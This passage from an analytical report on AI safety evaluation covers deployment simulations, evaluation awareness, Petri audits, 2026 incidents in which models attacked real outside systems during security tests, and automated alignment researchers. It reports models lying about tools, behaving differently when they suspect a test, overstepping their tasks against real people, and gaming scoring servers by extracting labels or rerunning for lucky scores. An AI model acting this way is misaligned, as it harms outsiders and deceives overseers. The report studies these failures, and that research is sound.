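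More computing allows more replays, which makes this kind of test more sensitive to rare faults. OpenAI puts the detection limit in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million replays. By the 3/n rule, a million replays without a failure would not rule out a rate of three in a million, which is 30 times higher.

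### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI also tests new models on difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. This method can be compared with Deployment Simulation on nine kinds of harmful content. In 13 cases, the rate of one kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92 per cent), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54 per cent). Three of the six misses with the difficult prompts concerned extremist content, which no model produced in that test, so the test could not detect a change. When smaller changes are included, Deployment Simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

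Across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get because some faults are always far more common than others. For example, models often invent facts and rarely praise extremists. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2.

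Williams and colleagues had planned to test whether the simulation beat that naive forecast, and it did not do so significantly (p = 0.66, where the usual standard is below 0.05). It came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The simulation was better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less. Developers can't fully exploit this pattern because they don't know before release which rates will change a lot.

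These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

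The simulation clearly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. But for the last three behaviours, it predicted that the rate would fall, and the rate actually rose.

Forecasts of direction were more reliable than forecasts of rates partly because they come from comparing one simulation with another. The simulation understated harassment by GPT-5.2 as well, producing 37.6 cases instead of 56. An error that affects both models equally cancels out in a comparison but not in a forecast of the actual rate.

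The team registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the model came out, and registered a new set on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

### Errors from the simulated surroundings

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for the answer. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated replies would have revealed it before release. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecast was 21 times too low.

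Chance can't explain an error of that size. If the team replayed about 200,000 conversations, roughly the number it had from GPT-5.2, it found three or four cases, while the true rate would have produced about 70. In the error formula b² + σ²/n, nearly all of the error came from the bias, b, so more replays would not have helped.

Such errors could come from two differences between simulation and real use. The simulated conversations began with messages that people had written to an older model, and the new model ran in a simulated environment. To separate the two, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations, which removed the first difference. Most of the largest errors remained, so the simulated environment had caused them. If the environment had been simulated perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

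Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was running the model on different software from that used to serve ChatGPT users. They have since corrected this. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a tool's output depends on things outside the conversation, such as the current contents of a website. If a simulated tool returns something different from the real one, the model's next step may also differ.

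The openings matter less, but fresh ones are probably better. In a typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, although updates to the models' instructions may have caused some of that variation.

### Imitating a coding agent's tools

Coding agents are even harder to simulate, since one job can involve hundreds of tool calls that read and change files. An unreleased model working on live systems might do the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore used a second model to invent the tools' replies, as Petri does, but gave it much more information. The second model could consult the record of the original job, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and a database of past tool calls and replies. It also had read-only access to network services.

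The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding jobs by OpenAI's own staff. They showed a judge model a real ending and a simulated ending to the same job and asked which was real. With no extra material, the judge chose the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time. With all the extra material, it did so 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected if it could not tell them apart. GPT-5.4 simulated the tools and was also the basis of the judge, so the judge may have missed flaws that another model or a person would notice.

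Comparing a simulation's results with known behaviour is a better check. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own past jobs, its simulated rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, just about within the margin of error. This shows that spending money on a better simulated environment can improve validity, at least when the new model acts roughly as the old one did. The records of past jobs help less when the new model takes a very different path.

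### What outsiders lose without company data

Outside researchers can use the same method with public conversations. WildChat is a collection of about a million chats from 2023 and 2024, recorded with the users' consent in return for free access to OpenAI's models. At Opus 4.7's prices, replaying a conversation with 1,000 tokens of input and a new 1,000-token reply costs 3 cents, so replaying 100,000 of them costs $3,000 before grading.

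Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent private conversations, but still useful. Their average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for the private conversations. They also correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would behave better 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that prediction errors were about 37 times as large in six agent-related categories as in the rest. These categories included faults such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a job. WildChat contains few agent tasks, and about two thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages. Some consisted only of a greeting.

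Companies also usually hide a model's full reasoning from outsiders. Without that reasoning, the average error for behaviours such as lying about tools rose only from 3.6-fold to 4-fold, but errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader may need the reasoning to see that the model was less sure than it claimed.

Outsiders would find the check after release the hardest part to replace. OpenAI could find out how wrong the WildChat forecasts were because it had the real rates. A university team could run the same replays on another company's model and never learn whether its forecasts came true. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than others, since it consists of conversations with earlier versions of ChatGPT.

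Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four companies, using replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of those models also had Petri scores, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. One explanation is that a model's behaviour in everyday chats partly predicts its behaviour when the stakes are high. Another is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday failings, such as inventing facts and misjudging when to refuse. In that case, a good overall score is weak evidence that a model will avoid the rare, serious misbehaviour that Petri's scenarios are designed to provoke.

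### Measuring evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which would make the result too reassuring. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a finished conversation was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for any thoughts about how people oversee or grade it, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

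| Source of the conversations | Separate copy calls it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning includes metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Deployment Simulation closely matches real use on all three measures. The traditional tests are easy to spot, often because of their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

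None of the three measures is complete. A separate copy may recognise a test when the model never considered whether it was being tested while working. Searches of the reasoning miss anything the model does not write down.

Evaluation awareness seems to harm safety tests more than capability tests. A monitor rated how strongly metagaming affected GPT-5.2's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged 50 in tests for scheming and 73 in tests for reward hacking, but below 10 in all four capability benchmarks. Models generally have to try to solve a mathematics problem whether or not it is part of a test, so a capabilities researcher can use the score either way. But a safety researcher often wants to know what a model does when it thinks nobody is checking. Cheap tests are therefore likely to give capabilities researchers more reliable information for their money than they give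 safety researchers.

UK AISI, a British institute, advises caution about later results from its sabotage tests, which Souly and colleagues developed, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In those results, Claude Mythos Preview continued an act of sabotage already under way 7 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. Models' growing awareness of being tested makes it harder to know how much of such a difference would remain in real use.

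### Making audits more realistic

Petri's developers have tried to remove signs that a model could use to recognize a test. Some come from the simulated setting, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a file that contradicts an earlier one. Others come from the task itself. For example, testing whether a model will abuse sensitive information requires giving it some, which can look suspicious on its own.

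For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends it back for rewriting if it seems unrealistic. The researchers also rewrote the scenarios with more background detail so that the auditor had less to invent. The classifier alone reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 37 per cent, the new scenarios alone by 22 per cent, and the two together by 47 per cent. The researchers counted only cases in which the model wrote that it was in a test, and they had no firm evidence of how much unspoken awareness had fallen.

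After the researchers made the tests more realistic, several models appeared to take drastic action on their own initiative less often. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had missed the opportunities to misbehave, which now came later and among more routine material. A better score on a more realistic test therefore may not mean that a model is safer.

Petri 3.0 has an optional add-on called Dish, which Anthropic designed to run audits with the model's real standing instructions and surrounding software. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that combining Dish with their method of refining the auditor's moves tripled the share of audits that a judge mistook for real use. In other work on coding agents, Anthropic found that this share was a smoother and more reliable measure than how often a model says it is in a test. Audits also became more realistic when the auditor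 had real instructions and tools to draw on.

Better wording does little to make a whole audit realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes models that learned to write messages more like those of real users. The messages became harder to tell from real ones, but whole audits for sycophancy did not, because their harmful subject matter and the unnatural course of the conversation still made them recognizable. More computing can remove many small flaws in an audit, but it can't change how rarely the tested situation arises in real use.

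### Real systems taken for simulations

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that models had entered real outside systems during security tests. Some of the models had treated the real internet as a simulation, which is the opposite problem from evaluation awareness.

Anthropic examined four incidents from its own testing. Each happened during an exercise in which a Claude model had to find hidden information on a practice network. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

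The models misread the situation in different ways. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. An internal research model tested its connection at length and concluded that it was inside a copy of the entire internet. It later corrected this conclusion and stopped, but when researchers replayed that part of the exercise, it usually carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified a company it had found as real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

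Anthropic replayed parts of these runs with and without altered evidence. Opus 4.7 engaged with the real company's system in about 69 per cent of unaltered replays. The rate was 67 per cent when Anthropic added proof that the company was real, but fell to 23 per cent when it added a notice that access was not permitted, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading. An explicit ban from the operator stopped the engagement completely. For this model, varying its permissions would have revealed more than making the test's surroundings more realistic.

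Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed how serious these problems were. The audits had never included a security exercise that could not be solved by permitted means and that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Anthropic has since added one, much as the IIHS designed a new crash test after studying real deaths.

Mythos 5's own account of its situation also misled an automated monitor. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 per cent when the researchers removed that reasoning. Researchers who rely on written reasoning to judge whether a model thinks it is in a test could be misled in a similar way.

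Anthropic suggests that models trained in many simulated environments may assume they are in another one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that its environment was simulated, which was true in training. Anthropic did not find a definite cause, and the behaviour became less common as training went on. If the suggestion is right, the cheap environments that make models more capable could also make their behaviour in safety tests harder to interpret.

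### Replaying the British incident

UK AISI had a separate incident in July 2026, during tests that deliberately gave models internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

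Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that case in a simulation with no internet access. They started from Mythos 5's own summary of its earlier work, written during the task, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the software's owner was a real person with no part in the exercise. Once they had added about four, the model usually said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside its task. Even with all 16, it continued in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

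Asking a model which actions would be wrong is much cheaper than watching it work on a long task, but in this case the answers were poor predictors of behavior. Six of the seven models often continued even though they said this would harm a real person. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question, and it was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the owner was real.

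The same team then ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, to see whether they would attack people outside the task. Anthropic had built a similar test for its own investigation. Both teams used internal versions of Petri, and four models took both tests:

| Model | Anthropic's test: at least one severely harmful action | UK AISI's test: attempted the final stage of an attack |
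|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

Both tests rank Mythos 5 as the worst by a wide margin, but their rates for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of about 100. Some of the difference arises because Anthropic counted a broader category of behaviour, which included faking an identity, an early step in an attack. Anthropic warns that its rates are probably too high because its auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour, and that it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use. Neither column predicts how often these models would attack someone in practice.

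Models' suspicion that they are being tested could distort the British results in either direction. GPT-6 Astra attempted the final stage in 32 per cent of runs, but in 89 per cent it wrote that its tools' replies were fabricated. It might behave better if it thought the harm was real, so 32 per cent may overstate how often it would make the attempt in actual use. The newer Claude models rarely or never attempted the final stage, but they suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models' low rates may therefore understate the risk in actual use. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

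Models also made the reverse mistake of taking the simulation for reality. All of them except GPT-6 Astra said more often that the imitated internet services were real than that they were simulated. This mistake is useful to researchers because the model then behaves more as it would in a real setting.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing bad behaviour when a model's output includes a claim that nothing around it is real, because the same claim appears in real use. They cite OpenAI's finding of such claims in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic. At that rate, a million agent jobs would include about 7,600 with such a claim.

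### Testing without the internet

Anthropic found more cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, and in October 2026 it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It announced this in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. UK AISI has also stopped giving models internet access by default in its security tests.

These restrictions protect outsiders, but they make good simulations more necessary. A researcher who wants to know how an agent will behave on the web now needs convincing imitations of the sites it will visit. At the prices Barber and Denain report, these imitation sites could cost a safety team far more than the test runs. AI companies have already bought many imitation sites to train their models, while universities and public institutes would have to build or buy their own.

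## What automated researchers have achieved in safety and in capabilities

Automated researchers rely on test scores even more than people do, because they can try hundreds of ideas and keep whichever scores best. In two 2026 studies, Anthropic gave them safety problems that could be scored automatically, and they outscored human researchers. For capabilities research, the best evidence is an outside estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are now improving.

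### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The April study was about weak-to-strong supervision. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them without always being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Researchers imitate this by having a small model label the training examples for a larger one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, which had to learn which of two chat replies was better. They scored each training method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

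(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and a student trained on correct labels would be right 80 per cent of the time, a method that gets the student to 70 per cent scores 0.5, because it closes half the gap. Problems whose solutions a program can score, like this one, are called outcome-gradable.

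Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97. Each agent proposed its own ideas, trained models, and sent predictions to a server that returned the score. The agents shared results on a forum and could copy one another's code. A training run took less than two hours.

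Each agent began with a different vague suggestion, such as trying interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on the same few ideas and made much less progress. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still scored almost three times as high as the humans. Nine copies of one model are therefore less useful than nine researchers who think differently. A fixed workflow also made the agents perform worse. When they could choose their own workflow, they tended to check an idea with a quick, cheap experiment before starting a full training run.

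The agents' work cost about $18,000. If the two humans worked eight hours a day, they worked 112 hours in total, which would have cost about $18,500 at $165 an hour, excluding computing costs. Anthropic therefore got a much better score from the agents for roughly the same money.

### Cheating, and a trial on a production model

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some trained the same model many times from different random starting points and kept the run that happened to score highest. Others extracted the correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

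Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the tests difficult to cheat, but none of them had predicted these tricks. They disqualified the cheating entries they detected. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

They then tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data. The better one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was about double the human result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

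A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system improved the score by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. This one trial of one idea is weak evidence for the claim in The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the results vanished in production. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report it scored 0.78 in the original experiment, so it was not the one that reached 0.97. The researchers also tried only one simple way of getting the production model to express its preferences, and the signal was too weak to correct the training labels.

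The failed trial still matters because the experiments were cheap only while the models were small. Wen and colleagues found that the agents tended to exploit features of their particular models and data. They warn that some ideas that fail on small models might work on large ones, so agents that test only on small models could also discard good ideas.

### Ten faults and thirty minutes per trial

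*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August) reports on agents that tried to fix ten known faults, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and revealing private information. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each trial allowed about 30 minutes of training on one H200, a data-centre chip.

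Before each trial, the agent wrote a short paper describing its method, so that it could not change its account after seeing the result. A monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agents were scored on three to five benchmarks per fault. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

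They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which is zero if any fraction is zero. A method that completely fixed two benchmarks but did not improve a third would therefore score zero.

The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In Petri audits, the selected methods made the models safer in almost every comparison. The gains also persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though these were still far smaller than leading commercial models.

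The methods that improved safety may also have made the models less useful. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but their tests were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults.

### Humans who could not test their ideas

For seven of the faults, 28 safety researchers proposed 30 methods, spending up to eight hours on each. Every researcher had written a paper on one of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the seven, no human proposal both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability.

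The humans never saw results for their ideas and could not revise them, while the agents saw about 150 results per fault. The comparison is therefore largely between untested ideas and ideas improved by experiment. In another test, 30 runs that started from a human proposal did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that the repeated trials mattered more than the starting idea, and is good evidence that cheap experiments help when the scores are sound.

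Anthropic's summary makes the agents' lead on deception look larger than it was. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent, but the human figure is the average of six proposals. It also reports that the best agent method did 20 per cent better than the best human one, which would mean that the best human method closed roughly two thirds of the gap.

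### Why the best of 150 scores is too high

Choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours methods that were lucky. Suppose 150 equally good methods are each tested on 200 questions and get half right on average. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of the 150 scores will on average be about 9 points, or 2.6 standard deviations, above the true value. The highest of four scores, about the number of human proposals for each fault, will on average be only 3.6 points too high.

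The bias in the August study could be larger or smaller than this. Averaging several benchmarks reduces the noise, but converting a score to a share of the remaining gap magnifies it. The bias is also smaller if some methods really are much better than others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the bias. The benchmark that the agents never saw is a fairer test of whether the top methods work.

The agents sometimes exploited the bias deliberately. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 trials, and in 26 of those the agent reran the same method to try to get a better score. One agent wrote that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the cheating entries became a reported method.

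For two of the faults, the researchers also ran Petri audits on methods from different points in the ranking. On Petri's ten-point scale, lower scores are safer:

| Method's position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| One tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
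| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The top-ranked methods did little or no better than those in the middle of the ranking. Four methods for each of two faults are too few to establish a general rule, but the result fits the selection formula, in which the value of further trials depends on how well the score tracks real merit. On average, the best score reached about four fifths of its final value in the first quarter of a run.

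### What happens with only one benchmark

When the agents had a single benchmark to improve, they usually found a method that raised the score without fixing the underlying fault. In one run on prompt injection, the winning method closed 71 per cent of the gap on the benchmark it was scored on, but only 2 per cent on a second benchmark, and it made the model worse on a third.

Chen and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks, which are disguised requests for harmful help. Three teams, each with eight agents, worked on different benchmarks and together trained and scored 453 methods. Every team improved its score on its benchmark, but its best method's average change on tests the team had not seen was close to zero.

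It is often easier to score well on a narrow test than to fix the behaviour it is meant to measure. If a benchmark measures only whether a model refuses harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets full marks. The researchers prevented this by rejecting models that refused too many harmless requests. On the StrongREJECT benchmark, the rejected methods closed 95 per cent of the gap and the accepted ones closed 43 per cent. A single trick is less likely to work on several varied benchmarks, so a method that improves scores on all of them is more likely to have changed the behaviour they all measure.

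More computing power did not remove the problem. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the agents improved ten safety measures at once, and the best accepted method scored 21.6. The highest score was 48.0, but the model that earned it refused too many harmless requests. In a similar run on a 72-billion-parameter model, the agents found the winning method about halfway through the week, and none of their next 112 attempts beat it.

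### An early version of Claude Opus 4.8

The August study also included a trial closer to real use, in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten faults in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. That version had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's safety training. Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the fully trained released model.

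The winning set contained about 2,400 examples. Anthropic describes it as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but the early version had already received some training on safety-related data. The agent also chose its data by their effect on the Petri score, so the 65 per cent figure partly measures how well the agent learned to satisfy that audit.

Even so, this is the strongest evidence so far that cheap automated research can help with a leading model. It also weakens the pessimistic reading of the April trial on Claude Sonnet 4, because here the agent worked directly on the large model instead of relying on an idea from a small one.

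### Why $22 and $4 an hour are different measures

The April agents cost $22 an hour, including both the tokens they used and the chips used to train models. The August agents cost about $4 an hour, but that figure covers only the tokens, so the comparison does not show that agents became five times cheaper.

The chips can cost much more than the tokens. In the week-long runs on larger models, each of the 12 agents had eight H100s. At $2.50 per H100 per hour, the chips would cost about $40,000 per run, compared with $8,000 for tokens at the August rate.

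Chen and colleagues compare an agent's cost of $4 an hour with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers, which makes the agent's labour about 37 times cheaper. If both need eight H100s, the hourly totals are $24 and $170, and the agent is only seven times cheaper. An hour of an agent's work may also achieve less than an hour of a person's. If the average of 6.4 hours needed to beat the humans is elapsed time, five agents used 32 agent-hours, about the same as the time the humans had for their four or so proposals.

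### How much faster capabilities are improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of the company's employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

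The main published measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduces the estimate to 1.4.

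METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't properly check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers speed up.

Anthropic's earlier public report claimed a smaller speedup. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

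Other measures also show rapid progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict text from the company's codebase after the first stage of training. The prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. This can't be compared directly with METR's factor of two, because a given fall in prediction error doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in useful ability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure also leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

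Part of the growth in AI capabilities comes from better software. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that software improvements reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about six each year. If that progress were twice as fast, the yearly factor would be about 36. Researchers find such improvements through experiments, so the estimate supports the view that capabilities research has a lot to gain from cheaper experiments.

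### From faster progress to faster researchers

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that if AI doubles the growth of capabilities, it must speed up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Capabilities grow through better software and larger training runs. If training runs keep growing at their usual pace, software has to make up the whole difference. If software normally accounts for between half and two thirds of progress, it has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double.

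Improving software takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, and only labour speeds up, then software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast, the range Cotra uses to allow for uncertainty, would therefore take four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easiest improvements sooner, so she suggests that about ten times as much labour may now be needed. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at around 12 times.

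If the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments were 0.5, with equal weights and the usual number of experiments, even unlimited labour could only double research output, which would not be enough to make software progress 2.5 times as fast. If METR's estimate is right, either labour replaces experiments more easily than this elasticity implies, or Anthropic has run more experiments or learned more from each one.

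Evidence on researchers' output is less certain. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code was as good as before, Kwa (2026) concluded from this report that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by the company's own models. Claude's judgement about research has improved too. In an internal test at difficult points in real projects, Claude matched the human's choice of next step 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says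 Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### No common scale

None of these sources measures the speed-up of safety research and the speed-up of capabilities research on the same scale:

| Evidence | Field | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Safety | 0.97, against 0.23 for humans | Success on one problem with small models |
| Chen and colleagues | Safety | 26 to 96 per cent of the gap closed | Improvement on benchmarks for ten known faults |
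| METR | Capabilities | About twice as fast | Growth in ability on well-specified tasks |
| Cotra and colleagues | Capabilities | About seven times as fast | Fall in the error when predicting text |
| Cotra | Capabilities | About ten times | Speed-up of researchers' labour |

The safety studies measure how much agents improved particular models, while METR's estimate compares a whole company's rate of progress with its earlier rate. A comparable estimate for safety would need several years of results from one unchanged set of tests. Petri came out only in October 2025, and its developers have since changed its test scenarios.

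By a rough calculation, safety research could keep up with capabilities under the assumptions of the earlier example, where experiments make up 20 per cent of costs in safety and 70 per cent in capabilities, with an elasticity of 1 in both. If agents make labour ten times as productive in both fields and the number of experiments stays the same, safety output rises 6.3-fold and capabilities output doubles, so s/c roughly triples.

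That assumes agents help with all kinds of safety research equally, but both of Anthropic's studies covered only problems that could be scored automatically. If agents speed up only a fifth of safety work tenfold, safety output rises by 17 per cent and s/c falls by about 40 per cent. To match a twofold rise in capabilities, agents would have to speed up nearly two thirds of safety work tenfold.

Anthropic could make the comparison easier by publishing the share of safety research and the share of capabilities research that Claude leads. Researchers could also repeat the August study with capability benchmarks, keeping the agents, budget and training time the same. They could then compare how long the agents took to beat human proposals in each field. For a fair test, the humans would need to be able to run experiments too.

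### Designing evaluations as the next bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. The August study supports this for problems that can be scored. Its researchers chose the benchmarks, checked about 25 examples and 25 model responses per benchmark by hand, and added rules against models that refused too much. Agents found methods that carried over to new tests when they worked with a broad set of tests, but hundreds of trials on a single benchmark produced almost nothing of wider use.

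The conclusion is less convincing for safety research as a whole. Anthropic says that it chose the April problem because it was unusually well suited to automation, and that alignment problems are often much "fuzzier" than capabilities problems. Bowkis and colleagues' objection applies here because good evaluations are hardest to design where human judgement is unreliable. Some faults are also too rare or too new to have a benchmark, so agents have no score to improve.

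Anthropic suggests that better methods of weak-to-strong supervision might help train agents to judge fuzzy tasks, such as planning a research project. But researchers would still need some trustworthy judgements of these tasks to find out whether the training had worked. For now, Wen and colleagues say they spend far less time checking the agents' ideas than they would have spent coming up with them. They expect checking to become harder if agents pursue high scores with methods that people can't follow.

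A good evaluation can also be slow. Chen and colleagues warn that some serious faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that safety may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. At 30 minutes per trial, one chip can train 336 models in a week. If each trial took two days, it could train only three or four, and many of the benefits of cheap experiments would disappear.

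A shortage of good evaluations is likely to slow safety research more than capabilities research, because capabilities researchers already have usable scores for many of the improvements they want. They need better evaluations too. METR's evidence mostly concerns well-specified tasks, so progress on less clearly defined work may be slower.

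## Who gets the compute when experiments become cheaper

When experiments need less computing power, AI companies decide how to use what is freed up. A safety team can run more experiments than before and still fall behind if most of the freed computing power goes to capabilities research or to serving customers.

### More use at a lower price

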